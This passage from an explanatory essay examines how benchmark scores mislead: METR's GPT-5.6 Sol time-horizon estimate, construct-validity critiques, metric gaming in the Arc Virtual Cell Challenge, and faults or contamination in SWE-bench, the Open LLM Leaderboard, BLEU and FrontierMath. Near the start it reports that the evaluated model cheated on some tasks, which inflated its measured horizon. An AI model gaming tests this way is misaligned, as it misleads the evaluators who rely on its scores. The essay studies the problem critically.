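| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

The range is this wide because the test contains few long tasks. METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. Once a model succeeds at most of the short tasks, the result depends on the long ones. The news site The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

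METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Even the lowest may be too high, because METR might have missed some of the cheating. It may also be too low, because the model could have completed some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might get a different horizon from the same model.

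METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A language model's score can rise through shortcuts that no person intended, while organisers have always had to deal with contestants who game a metric deliberately. Testing the model on new tasks won't necessarily help, because the same shortcuts may work on those too, so somebody has to look at how the model got its result.

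### What the name of a test promises

Even if a model had not seen the questions in training, had no more practice than the models it was compared with and used no shortcuts, its score would still measure only how well it answered one particular set of questions. Benchmarks are often named for a much broader ability. GLUE, for instance, stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. Raji and colleagues argue that no data set can measure a general ability of this kind. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world, but has a last door, marked "Everything Else", that leads outside.

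Raji and colleagues' argument is mainly about how people choose benchmark tasks. To measure general language understanding, a benchmark's creators would need to start from a theory of that ability and pick tasks to cover it, but according to Raji and colleagues, they mostly use whatever tasks are available. DARPA's earlier shared tests covered narrow jobs such as transcribing speech, so anyone could ask whether the test resembled the job. Nobody can make that comparison for "understanding" in general. Raji and colleagues don't deny that these benchmarks are useful, and they accept that GLUE may test a fairly definite ability, applying what a model learned from one language task to another, but they object to calling this general understanding.

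In the rankings of Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores across all 24 benchmarks after equal preparation. This shows that models which do well on one test tend to do well on the others, but not that the tests measure one general ability. In a school with pupils of all ages, height and vocabulary would also share a common factor, because both increase with age, yet height doesn't measure vocabulary. The amount of computation spent on pretraining may play a similar role for language models, since it is known to correlate with the largest factor in such scores before equal preparation. Most of the 24 benchmarks also use multiple-choice questions, so the factor may not extend to other kinds of work.

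Freiesleben and Zezulka suggest a more practical way to check a broad claim, which is to divide it into steps and look for evidence for each. For ImageNet, the steps go from the test images to new images of the same kind, then to other image classification tests, and finally to image classification in general. The same steps apply to the claim that a high GSM8K score shows mathematical reasoning. Results on GSM1k support the first step, to new questions of the same kind, at least for the leading models of 2024. Scores on other mathematics tests would be evidence for the second. The last step, to mathematical reasoning in general, needs an argument about mathematics as well as more data, because GSM8K problems require only the four basic arithmetic operations and their answers are meant to be positive whole numbers.

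Maria Eriksson and her colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. Their review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, includes many examples of failures at that last step. One study it covers examined four tests of social bias in language models and found that none properly defined what it was measuring, so words such as "stereotype" could mean different things in different questions. Another found that a program that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays was detecting the tube that doctors insert to treat them. The program's performance fell by more than 20% when the researchers removed the images with tubes from the training data.

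The review also reports an objection to using professional exams as tests, that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. More worrying for anyone who relies on safety tests, a 2024 study found that scores on many of them rise with a model's general capabilities. A company could then present an ordinary improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

These cases show that a test can fail to measure the ability it is named for, but the review can't show how often this happens. Eriksson and colleagues started from the paper by Raji and colleagues and followed references and citations from there, so they were likely to find wide agreement with it. They also left out papers that mainly introduce or use benchmarks, the most likely place for a defence of a test's validity. They make at least one error, listing HellaSwag, a test of common sense, among the tests of ethics.

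One study they cite examined 24 leading benchmarks for language models and found that only four supplied the code needed to reproduce the published results. No more than ten had run their tests several times or reported whether differences were statistically significant.

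## What did the organisers of the Virtual Cell Challenge learn from a fixed metric?

In 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit biology research organisation in Palo Alto, ran the Virtual Cell Challenge. The contest should have been safe from contamination, because the institute collected new data for it and kept the test answers hidden. Many teams still raised their scores by making their predictions less realistic, which was possible because of how the organisers had combined three metrics into one number. The organisers later acknowledged much of this and changed the scoring for 2026.

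### The task and its three metrics

A gene is active when a cell copies it into RNA, and biologists measure its activity by counting the copies. If they silence one gene, the activity of other genes may rise or fall. Contestants had to predict these changes with a computer model, called a virtual cell. A good enough model would let researchers simulate silencing thousands of genes and keep laboratory work for the most promising ones.

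Arc Institute (2025) launched the Virtual Cell Challenge in June with a first prize of $100,000. Arc modelled it on CASP, the protein structure contest, and one stated aim was to "stress-test our evaluation framework". Arc had silenced 300 genes, one at a time, in a line of human embryonic stem cells and measured about 1,000 cells for each. Contestants could train on the results for 150 of the genes. Arc used another 50 for the running leaderboard and the last 100 to choose the winners. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, more than 1,200 teams submitted results and more than 300 made a final entry.

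The differential expression score measures how well a model predicts which genes change when another gene is silenced. For each silenced gene, a statistical test identifies the other genes whose activity differs between the silenced cells and untreated "control" cells, first in the real data and then in the prediction. The score is the share of the truly changed genes that are also on the predicted list. If 100 genes really changed and the predicted list contains 30 of them, the score is 0.30. When the predicted list is longer than the true one, the scoring program cuts it to the true length, keeping the genes with the largest predicted changes.

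The perturbation discrimination score measures whether a model can tell the effect of silencing one gene from the effect of silencing another. The model predicts each effect as a list of about 18,000 changes, one for each gene measured. The scoring program adds up the absolute differences between this list and the real effect of silencing the same gene, then does the same for each of the other silenced genes. The score is 1 if the correct gene has the smallest total and 0 if it has the largest. Guessing gives about 0.5.

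The third metric, mean absolute error, is the average gap between predicted and real activity across all genes, so lower is better.

Arc explained these choices in a commentary in the journal *Cell*, which Zhang reposts in *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025*. The organisers expected that a model could do fairly well on differential expression by always listing the genes that change most often. They included discrimination partly because such a model would do no better than chance on it. They also promised to "enforce minimum thresholds on all metrics", so that no team could do well on one by sacrificing the others. But in the contest, they imposed no penalty for scoring below the baseline on any metric.

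### How the metrics became one score

The baseline predicts the same effect for every silenced gene, the average effect in the training data. *A little foray into the virtual cell challenge*, a blog post by the contestant lcmchris, reports the baseline's raw scores on the leaderboard data as 0.514 for discrimination, 0.106 for differential expression and 0.027 for error.

Let s be a model's raw score on a metric and b the baseline's. For discrimination and differential expression, where 1 is perfect, the rescaled score is

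(s − b) / (1 − b).

For error, where 0 is perfect, the rescaled score is (b − s)/b. Negative rescaled scores count as 0. The total is the average of the three rescaled scores, and contestants usually quote it as a percentage.

Another contestant, LaPierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, describes this rule in words. Arc's own documents agree with it as far as they go. The description of Arc Institute's *cell-eval*, the scoring program, includes a command for normalising results against a baseline but no formula. The Arc Institute also confirms in its review of the contest that entries paid no penalty for an error worse than the baseline's. A reported result allows a further check. Chu, in *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, describes an entry that scored 0.239 on differential expression and 0.519 on discrimination, with an error of 0.157. The formula gives

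( 0.133/0.894 + 0.005/0.486 + 0 ) / 3 = 0.053,

and the total that Chu reports is 5.3.

The rescaling made the metrics worth different amounts:

| Metric | Baseline | Improvement in raw score | Gain in total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.514 | 0.01 | 0.69 points |
| Differential expression | 0.106 | 0.01 | 0.37 points |
| Mean absolute error | 0.027 | 0.001 | 1.23 points, but only below the baseline |

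A raw gain on discrimination counted 1.84 times as much as the same gain on differential expression, because guessing already scores about 0.5 on discrimination and the rescaling stretches the remaining half over the whole range. The team that came second built its method around this roughly double weight.

Differential expression also had a ceiling that the formula ignored. LaPierre split the real cells for each silenced gene into two halves and scored one half as if it were a prediction of the other. It scored only about 0.39. The statistical test ranks cells by a gene's activity, and for genes with almost no activity, one or two stray RNA molecules can look like a real change. When silencing a gene had little effect, nearly all the "changed" genes were noise of this kind. A raw score of 0.39 adds 10.6 points to the total, out of the 33.3 that each metric nominally offered. (The true ceiling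 may be a little higher, since each half had only half the cells.)

Contrary to what lcmchris suggests, reducing error raised the score faster than improving either of the other two metrics, but almost no entry had a low enough error to benefit. Most genes barely respond when another gene is silenced, and their measured activity is noisy, so a baseline that predicts the average is hard to beat. Once a model's error exceeded the baseline's, further error did not lower its score. Chu's entry, with nearly six times the baseline's error, therefore scored the same on this metric as one slightly worse than the baseline.

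According to LaPierre, the winning entry's error was more than 37 times the baseline's and was still the lowest in the top ten. Without the floor at zero, an error 37 times the baseline's would have a rescaled score of 1 − 37 = −36. Even with perfect scores of 1 on the other two metrics, the total would be (1 + 1 − 36)/3, or about −1,130 on the percentage scale. LaPierre calculates that all the top 50 entries would have had negative totals without the floor, and considers the floor the contest's biggest mistake.

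But simply removing the floor would have caused a different problem. The baseline scores 0, so a team could have beaten all 50 of those entries by submitting the average effect for every gene. A limit at several times the baseline's error might have stopped the wildest predictions and still let teams take some risks. That would have been closer to the minimum thresholds Arc first announced.

### Why exaggeration paid

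Once error no longer mattered, teams could raise their discrimination score by enlarging their predictions. LaPierre explains the effect with a single measured gene. Suppose that silencing gene A raises the measured gene's activity by 1 unit and silencing gene B raises it by 0.1. A prediction of 1 for gene A is exactly right, and it is 0.9 closer to A's real effect than to B's. A prediction of 10 is badly wrong, but its distances are 9 and 9.9, so it is still 0.9 closer to A's. A prediction of 0.55 is equally far from both. Overestimating A's effect therefore doesn't hurt the match in this example, though underestimating it can.

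With more genes, enlarging a prediction can turn a wrong match into a right one. Suppose silencing A changes two other genes by 4 and 2 units, while silencing B changes them by 0 and 1. A model predicts changes of 1 and 1 for A, which are in the right direction but too small.

| Prediction for A | Distance to A's real effect (4, 2) | Distance to B's real effect (0, 1) | Nearer effect |
|---|---|---|---|
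| (1, 1) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 0 = 1 | B |
| (10, 10) | 6 + 8 = 14 | 10 + 9 = 19 | A |
| (100, 100) | 96 + 98 = 194 | 100 + 99 = 199 | A |

The first prediction is closer to B because B's effect is small, and any small prediction is close to a small effect. Multiplying the prediction by 10 removes this advantage. The prediction is then closer to A by 5 units, and this gap stays the same however large the predicted values get.

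Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, work out the general case. Let p be the predicted effect, t the true one and w the effect of silencing some other gene, each with one entry per gene j. When the multiplier is large enough, the distance to t minus the distance to w settles at

−[ Σⱼ sign(pⱼ)·tⱼ − Σⱼ sign(pⱼ)·wⱼ ].

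In the example this is −(6 − 1) = −5. The result depends only on the signs of the predictions, not their sizes. A model then wins a match by predicting the right direction of change for the genes that actually change most.

They tested this on real data by using the effects of silencing 115 genes in a different human cell line as predictions for Arc's stem cells. With the contest's distance, these predictions scored barely above 0.5, about the same as guessing. With cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size, they scored nearly 0.8. Rescaling each prediction to the overall size of the true effect left the contest's score close to 0.5. Multiplying all the predictions by larger and larger constants made that score rise sharply and then level off.

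Liu and colleagues deny that this is "hacking" and call it an inherent property of such distances. Their team finished third in the contest with a method whose last step multiplies every prediction by a constant, chosen on the training data to suit the discrimination score. They have a point, because the enlarged predictions scored well by using real information about directions, which the original metric had largely hidden. But anyone who used the enlarged numbers as forecasts of gene activity would be badly misled, and Liu and colleagues also write that enlarging predictions can inflate the score artificially.

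They suggest two repairs. Organisers could use cosine similarity, although this makes high scores easier to get, since a prediction only has to point slightly more towards the true effect than towards the others. Organisers could also keep the existing distance but rescale every prediction to the size of the true effect before scoring, which is a stricter test. In two dimensions and with straight-line distance, a prediction is certain to be nearer to the true effect than to another effect at right angles to it only if the prediction points within 60 degrees of the true effect.

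### Naming the right genes without knowing which gene was silenced

Chu and two classmates looked for weaknesses in the differential expression score. In the training data, the genes that the test most often marked as changed were the most active ones. The organisers had told contestants how many cells they had measured for each silenced gene and how many RNA molecules they typically counted in a cell. The team used these figures to estimate how many genes had changed, then listed that many of the most active genes. This produced the entry that scored 0.239 on differential expression, more than twice the baseline.

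By mid-October contestants were discussing a cruder method on the contest's Discord forum. They supplied their own control cells along with their predictions, so they could submit the controls as raw counts and the silenced cells as logarithms. Nearly every gene then appeared to have changed, and the active genes appeared to have changed most. The scoring program cut this list to the number of genes that had really changed, keeping the largest changes, so contestants didn't need to estimate that number.

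Arc updated the program to reject entries that mixed the two scales. Chu then found a way round the check by setting the control cells close to zero and submitting the average untreated cell as the prediction for every silenced gene. This scored 0.32 for differential expression and about 10.2 overall on the training data, but Chu found it too late to try on the leaderboard. Because the prediction was the same for every gene, it contained no information about what the contest was meant to test. Its differential expression score was still not far below the 0.39 that LaPierre got by comparing real cells with real cells.

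Other contestants claimed larger effects. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports forum posts claiming that such transformations multiplied a score several times and sometimes made random data score better than the top models, but it gives no figures. The claims are believable for differential expression, given what Chu found, but harder to believe for discrimination, because a prediction unrelated to the silenced gene should still score about 0.5 on average, whatever its size.

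Luck could also move a leaderboard score. For random guesses, the discrimination score for one gene is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average over the leaderboard's 50 genes has a standard deviation of about 0.04. That equals nearly three points of the total score, and many entries scored only around five. Harlan Stevens, one of Chu's teammates, tried predicting each gene's effect by copying the training gene with the most similar name. This scored 4.8, compared with 4.5 when he matched genes by their known functions. The difference is much too small to mean anything, and a programming mistake also affected both results. Until Arc corrected it in early October, the discrimination metric ignored whether a gene's activity rose or fell.

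Some contestants gamed the metrics openly, and two leading entries on the final leaderboard were named "Leaderboard Hacker" and "Hackathon Champion". This was the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, but much of the trouble came from teams that trained their models to score well on the published metrics, as contestants normally do. The winners, from the company BioMap, trained theirs to improve the discrimination and differential expression scores, with only a small weight on error.

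### What the organisers concluded

During the contest, the organisers defended the floor at zero. In a Discord statement that lcmchris quotes, they wrote that they chose not to penalise a model for doing badly on one metric because it might still do well on others. They acknowledged that some leading models had very poor error scores, but thought the error metric could still separate the teams if somebody found a way to improve their score on it.

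By December the organisers had accepted that this had not happened. In its review, the Arc Institute wrote that almost all models had done worse than the baseline on mean absolute error (MAE), which "effectively excluded MAE from competitive optimization". Changing the rules midway would have been unfair to the contestants, so Arc kept them and added a Generalist Prize, also worth $100,000. The organisers ranked the 50 highest-scoring final entries separately on seven metrics, the original three plus four that Arc had used to test its own model. The entry with the best average rank would win.

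A team from Altos Labs, a biotechnology company, won this prize without placing in the top three of the main contest. LaPierre's entry, a simple form of regression, came 38th in the main contest but tenth on the generalist ranking, so the choice of metrics affected which entries ranked well. The new prize only partly corrected this, because teams had to reach the top 50 on the old scoring to be eligible. Turbine, a company that finished 15th, reports in *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) that one of the four added metrics also gave unexpectedly high scores to models that predict one average profile for each silenced gene instead of individual cells.

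Arc argued that the winners had done more than game the metrics. It wrote that teams "still needed to capture real biological signals" to do well on differential expression and reach the top. There is good evidence for this on discrimination. Liu and colleagues' copied effects scored nearly 0.8 by cosine similarity, and enlarging predictions helps only if their directions are right. Turbine attributes most of its model's predictive power to a few earlier experiments in which researchers had silenced genes in other cells, and LaPierre found that similarities between genes in such experiments were the only features that helped much. After the results came out, Chu wrote that the winning methods all relied on some biology, though the top ones had not tried to get the size of the effects right.

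The claim is less convincing for differential expression, the metric that Arc names. Chu's last trick scored 0.32 on it without using any information about the silenced gene, which shows that a high score on this metric was poor evidence of biological knowledge. But that score was on the training data and far from a winning total, so it doesn't show that a leading team succeeded this way.

Arc wrote that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all metrics, though they had improved considerably on discrimination and on finding the genes that change. Simple models did better than many people expected. Turbine argues that this was because the contest had much less useful data than its 300,000 cells suggest. Cells of one line with the same gene silenced are nearly alike, so the full set amounts to about 300 useful data points, and a large neural network has little to learn from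 the rest.

Contestants also disagreed about whether better metrics would be enough. pablormier, in *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, calls the metrics well intentioned but too limited to assess models reliably. Turbine thinks they were a reasonable first attempt and less flawed than critics claimed, since people haven't agreed on what a virtual cell is for. LaPierre raises the same difficulty by comparing the contest with CASP. When CASP began, a protein's structure was already a clear and useful thing to predict, and errors could be measured as distances between atoms. The distance between two lists of 18,000 gene activities is harder to interpret, because some genes matter to the cell far more than others, and which ones matter depends on what the researcher wants to know. Turbine would rather test models on outcomes such as whether the cells survive, which would make the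 purpose clear but require a separate test for each use.

### The 2026 contest

In Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), the organisers warned that a score built from too few measures "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology". They replaced the three metrics with six, which the documentation of Arc Institute's *cell_eval2*, the new scoring program, describes:

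| What the metric measures | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|
| Whether the predicted effects can be told apart | Uses cosine similarity |
| Size of the error in gene activity | Corrects for sampling noise |
| Whether the predicted directions of change are right | New |
| How far down the list of genes the directions stay right | New |
| Whether the predicted and real sets of responding genes agree | Also penalises wrongly named genes |
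| Accuracy of the predicted size of each change | New |

Multiplying every prediction by 10 no longer helps a team on discrimination, because cosine similarity ignores overall size. The rescaling also changed, so that 1 is now the score a repeat of the experiment would get instead of a perfect score, while 0 is still the average-effect baseline. If Arc had rescaled differential expression this way in 2025, LaPierre's 0.39 would have counted as a 1, and a raw gain of 0.01 would have been worth 1.2 points instead of 0.37. Palla's *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* describes similar upper limits that researchers had proposed before. The new program also seems to have closed the loophole created by using contestants' own control cells, since the documentation lists that as a feature of the old standard.

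Four of the six metrics may still have a weakness, because they depend on the same kind of statistical test that LaPierre blamed for marking noise as change. Measuring against a repeat of the experiment accounts for the amount of noise, but a model could still score higher by learning which genes the test tends to mark.

The task also became harder. Arc silenced genes in six cell lines from different tissues and released no training set. Contestants received only the activity of untreated cells from each line and the list of genes to silence, though they could train on any other data they had. Arc used three lines for the running leaderboard and the other three to decide the winner, so a model tuned to the leaderboard would still be tested on unfamiliar cells. The new task is closer to what biologists need, because many cells, such as rare or diseased ones, are difficult to experiment on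 directly.

Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing equipment, announced in November 2026 that it had won the challenge, ahead of about 1,500 competitors. In its press release, Illumina credits a new algorithm and the Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of gene-silencing experiments in more than 200 cell lines that it is producing with pharmaceutical companies. It calls the predictions highly accurate on "biologically meaningful metrics" but gives no scores.

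The win alone therefore doesn't show that the new scoring helped. Illumina may have won because it had the best method or because it had more relevant data than its rivals, and we can't tell which because the contest allowed any training data. Arc also changed the task and the metrics in the same year, so even a full table of results would be hard to compare with the 2025 results. The table would at least show whether the leading models had beaten the baseline on error, which almost none had done the year before.

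## What have other organisers conceded, and what did they change?

The Arc Institute rewrote its scoring after contestants raised their scores with worse predictions. Other organisers who have published accounts of problems with their benchmarks mostly admit to wrong answer keys, scoring programs that reject correct work, and questions that have become too easy or have leaked into training data. Few of them describe gaming.

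### Coding tests that rejected correct programs

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether a language model can repair real software. Each problem comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and includes a description of a fault and the code from before the fix. The model changes the code, and the scoring program runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set checks that the fault is gone, and the other checks that nothing else has broken.

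Some of the tests in SWE-bench were unfair, so OpenAI asked engineers to check 1,699 of its problems, with three people reviewing each. OpenAI released 500 that passed, which *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a more reliable benchmark. AI companies soon routinely quoted their scores on it when they released a model.

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One problem asked for a change that would let a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests tried to load a function called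 get_annotation, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for work that the description didn't ask for. For example, the original fix to one mathematical function repaired three bugs, and the tests checked all three repairs, but the model saw a description of only one bug.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, which left little room for honest progress. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, and some of those may have the opposite fault, with tests that accept incomplete repairs. Models will usually pass such tests, so checking only the problems they fail will rarely reveal this fault.

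The second admission was that the benchmark was contaminated. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points of its score. The tests for one of these problems required a new setting called edit_only that the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that a later version of the software had such a setting. It may have learned this from the software's release notes, which are reasonable training material for a coding assistant.

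OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorised about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details for some problems. Given only a problem's identification code, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected line and its position in the file. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised, so the audit doesn't show how much of a score came from memory.

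OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, because its own models competed on the benchmark it was judging. It chose the problems to audit by looking at where its own model failed, so it was more likely to find faults that had lowered its score than faults that had raised it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models but doesn't sell any, also marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which supports OpenAI's main conclusion.

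### The replacement lasted five months

In the same February announcement, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which it had found to be less contaminated. Scale AI, the data company behind the benchmark, had promised harder tasks and code that models had not yet seen in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

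An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, which could run the tests and read the surrounding code, investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task.

| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tests too lenient | 4.1% of all tasks | 9.4% of all tasks |
| Other faults | 23.3% of all tasks | 24.7% of all tasks |

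*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two counts appear to disagree with this, mostly because they include tasks with lenient tests, which don't make a task unsolvable. The last row subtracts those tasks, which brings both counts close to the top of the audit's range. The auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

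The best score is hard to reconcile with these faults. A model that scored 80.3% passed 587 tasks, but the engineers considered only 482 tasks sound. It must therefore have passed at least 105 broken ones, and lenient tests can account for only about 69 of those. By the agents' lower count of broken tasks, it passed at least 56, and lenient tests can account for about 30. Either way, the model passed at least two dozen tasks that had some other fault. It may have guessed unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or the reviewers may have been too severe. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

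OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write coding benchmarks from scratch. Bug reports and existing tests don't make good benchmarks, because programmers write the reports for colleagues who can ask questions and the tests to check one particular repair.

### The end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets, started the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 after its researchers found it nearly impossible to reproduce published scores. Developers had not shared their code, or had chosen settings that favoured their own models. The leaderboard ran every model on the same questions in the same way, and more than two million people visited it in ten months.

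In June 2024 the maintainers of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard replaced all its tests. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives their reasons. Models had reached human scores on several tests, including MMLU. Some had possibly trained on test questions or close copies, particularly of GSM8K. There were also mistakes in the tests' implementation. For example, the program that scored GSM8K treated a colon as the end of an answer, which penalised models that wrote at length.

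The maintainers called the first problem, that models had matched people on the test, saturation, but a test can still rank models that match people. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the top models, which is a better definition for a leaderboard.

The new version also averaged its tests differently. Guessing earns about 50 on a test with two choices but 0 on a test where the model has to write the answer, so the maintainers rescaled every test to make guessing worth 0 and a perfect score 100. Their blog post compares two imaginary models:

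| Model | Written test | Two-choice test | Raw average | Two-choice test, rescaled | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 52 | 26 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 25 | 0 | 5 |

Model B wins only if a score below guessing counts as 0. Without that floor, its score of 40 would become −20 and its new average would be −5. The Virtual Cell Challenge had a similar floor, which hid enormous errors. The floor does little harm here, because a score below guessing on a two-choice test is usually due to chance.

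The new mathematics test had its own scoring problems. Models had to finish with a fixed sentence containing the answer, and the scoring program often found no answer if they worded it differently. It also marked 0.333333 wrong when the answer key had 1/3. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes asked about one model's low score, and the maintainers replied that such models weren't following the format of the examples.

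In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's scoring program and re-scored all 3,751 models. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 4.66 points. The gains were uneven, which changed the ranking. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models. The top four models kept their places in the overall ranking, but many lower down rose by 200 places or more.

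The maintainers closed the leaderboard a month later, on 13 March. They thought its tests missed newer skills such as reasoning and carrying out tasks as an agent, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026). The next day burtenshaw posted a list of other leaderboards on Hugging Face's site and argued that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company. A user replied that the maintainers only needed to change the tests every few months. That would have been a lot of work, since they had spent a couple of weeks checking the 2024 tests by hand and had still missed the faulty mathematics scorer.

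### Replacing a metric in translation

A sentence has many good translations, so organisers can't simply check a system's output against one right answer. WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, runs contests for translation systems and also for the metrics that score them. For many years the usual metric was BLEU, which researchers at IBM introduced in 2002. It compares a system's output with a translation by a person, known as the reference:

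BLEU = b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4).

Here p₁ is the share of words in the output that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for two-, three- and four-word sequences. The factor b is 1, or less than 1 if the output is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the plan on Tuesday".

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
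| The committee accepted the plan on Tuesday | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 0.49 |
| On Tuesday the committee turned down the proposal | 5/8 | 2/7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first output reverses the meaning, and the second is correct. Researchers calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which reduces the effect of such cases, but a system still scores higher when it happens to choose the same words as the reference.

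Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, compared metrics by how well they agreed with expert human ratings of translations from news, social media, online shopping and chat. Neural metrics, which use trained networks to judge a translation, agreed with the experts more closely, and the organisers put "Stop Using BLEU" in their subtitle. They also acknowledged in WMT's *Challenge Sets Subtask* that BLEU's limitations were well known but those of the newer metrics were not, and invited people to build examples that would expose the newer metrics' limitations.

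A neural metric can also become a target. A team can have its system produce 100 translations of each sentence and submit the one the metric rates highest. Suppose the 100 are equally good and the metric's ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The submitted translation will then be overrated by about 2.5 units on average. A longer test doesn't reduce this bias. Over 1,000 sentences, the errors for an ordinary system average out to about 0.03 units, but the selected translations are still overrated by about 2.5 units, because choosing the highest rating favours upward errors on every sentence. If the translations varied in quality as much as the metric's errors varied, half of the apparent gain would be real.

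A ranking by such a metric therefore needs to be checked against ratings from people who had no part in the selection. WMT collects human ratings for this purpose, but it advises researchers not to use one set from 2021 because the organisers found bugs in it.

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, written by expert mathematicians and mostly kept private. It originally had 300 problems in three tiers and 50 research-level ones in a fourth. Epoch's estimate of how many were faulty kept rising. Epoch's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* mentions known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and cautiously allows for 10%. In January 2026, Epoch adjusted several models' scores because of one faulty grading program and one faulty question (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). In May, a notice on Epoch's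 *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final share of faulty problems at 42%.

Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar. This fits Hardt's view that benchmarks are better for ranking models than for measuring how good they are. The corrections did more to weaken claims about the scores themselves. Epoch had used the 10% allowance to estimate that 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. That estimate now has little support, because a model will usually fail a question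 whose recorded answer is wrong, however good it is at mathematics.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier and their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once over two runs, including five of the 20 hidden problems (25%) and three of the 28 visible ones (11%). If OpenAI had trained the model on the visible problems, the model should have solved a larger share of those, but eight solved problems are too few to prove much.

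### Faulty, worn out or gamed

OpenAI and Epoch mainly conceded that the tests were faulty. Hugging Face conceded that its tests were faulty and had also become too easy for current models. Contamination is harder to classify because it can happen by accident. OpenAI first noticed it in its own models.

Hugging Face came closer to describing gaming. Some models near the top of its leaderboard came from more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning and merging (combining the weights of several models), and hardly anyone used them. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* warns that merged models tend to score higher than their actual performance warrants. This can happen without cheating, because developers who keep whichever merge scores best and then merge again are overfitting the test in the way Blum and Hardt described. The maintainers responded by marking a list of recommended models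 and letting users vote on which models to test first.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Chatbot Arena's organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please voters. They also said they were changing their rules.

Organisers need a different fix for each of these problems, because correcting an answer key won't stop contestants from tuning models to the test, and hiding the questions won't correct errors in the key.

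### What the remedies fix and cost

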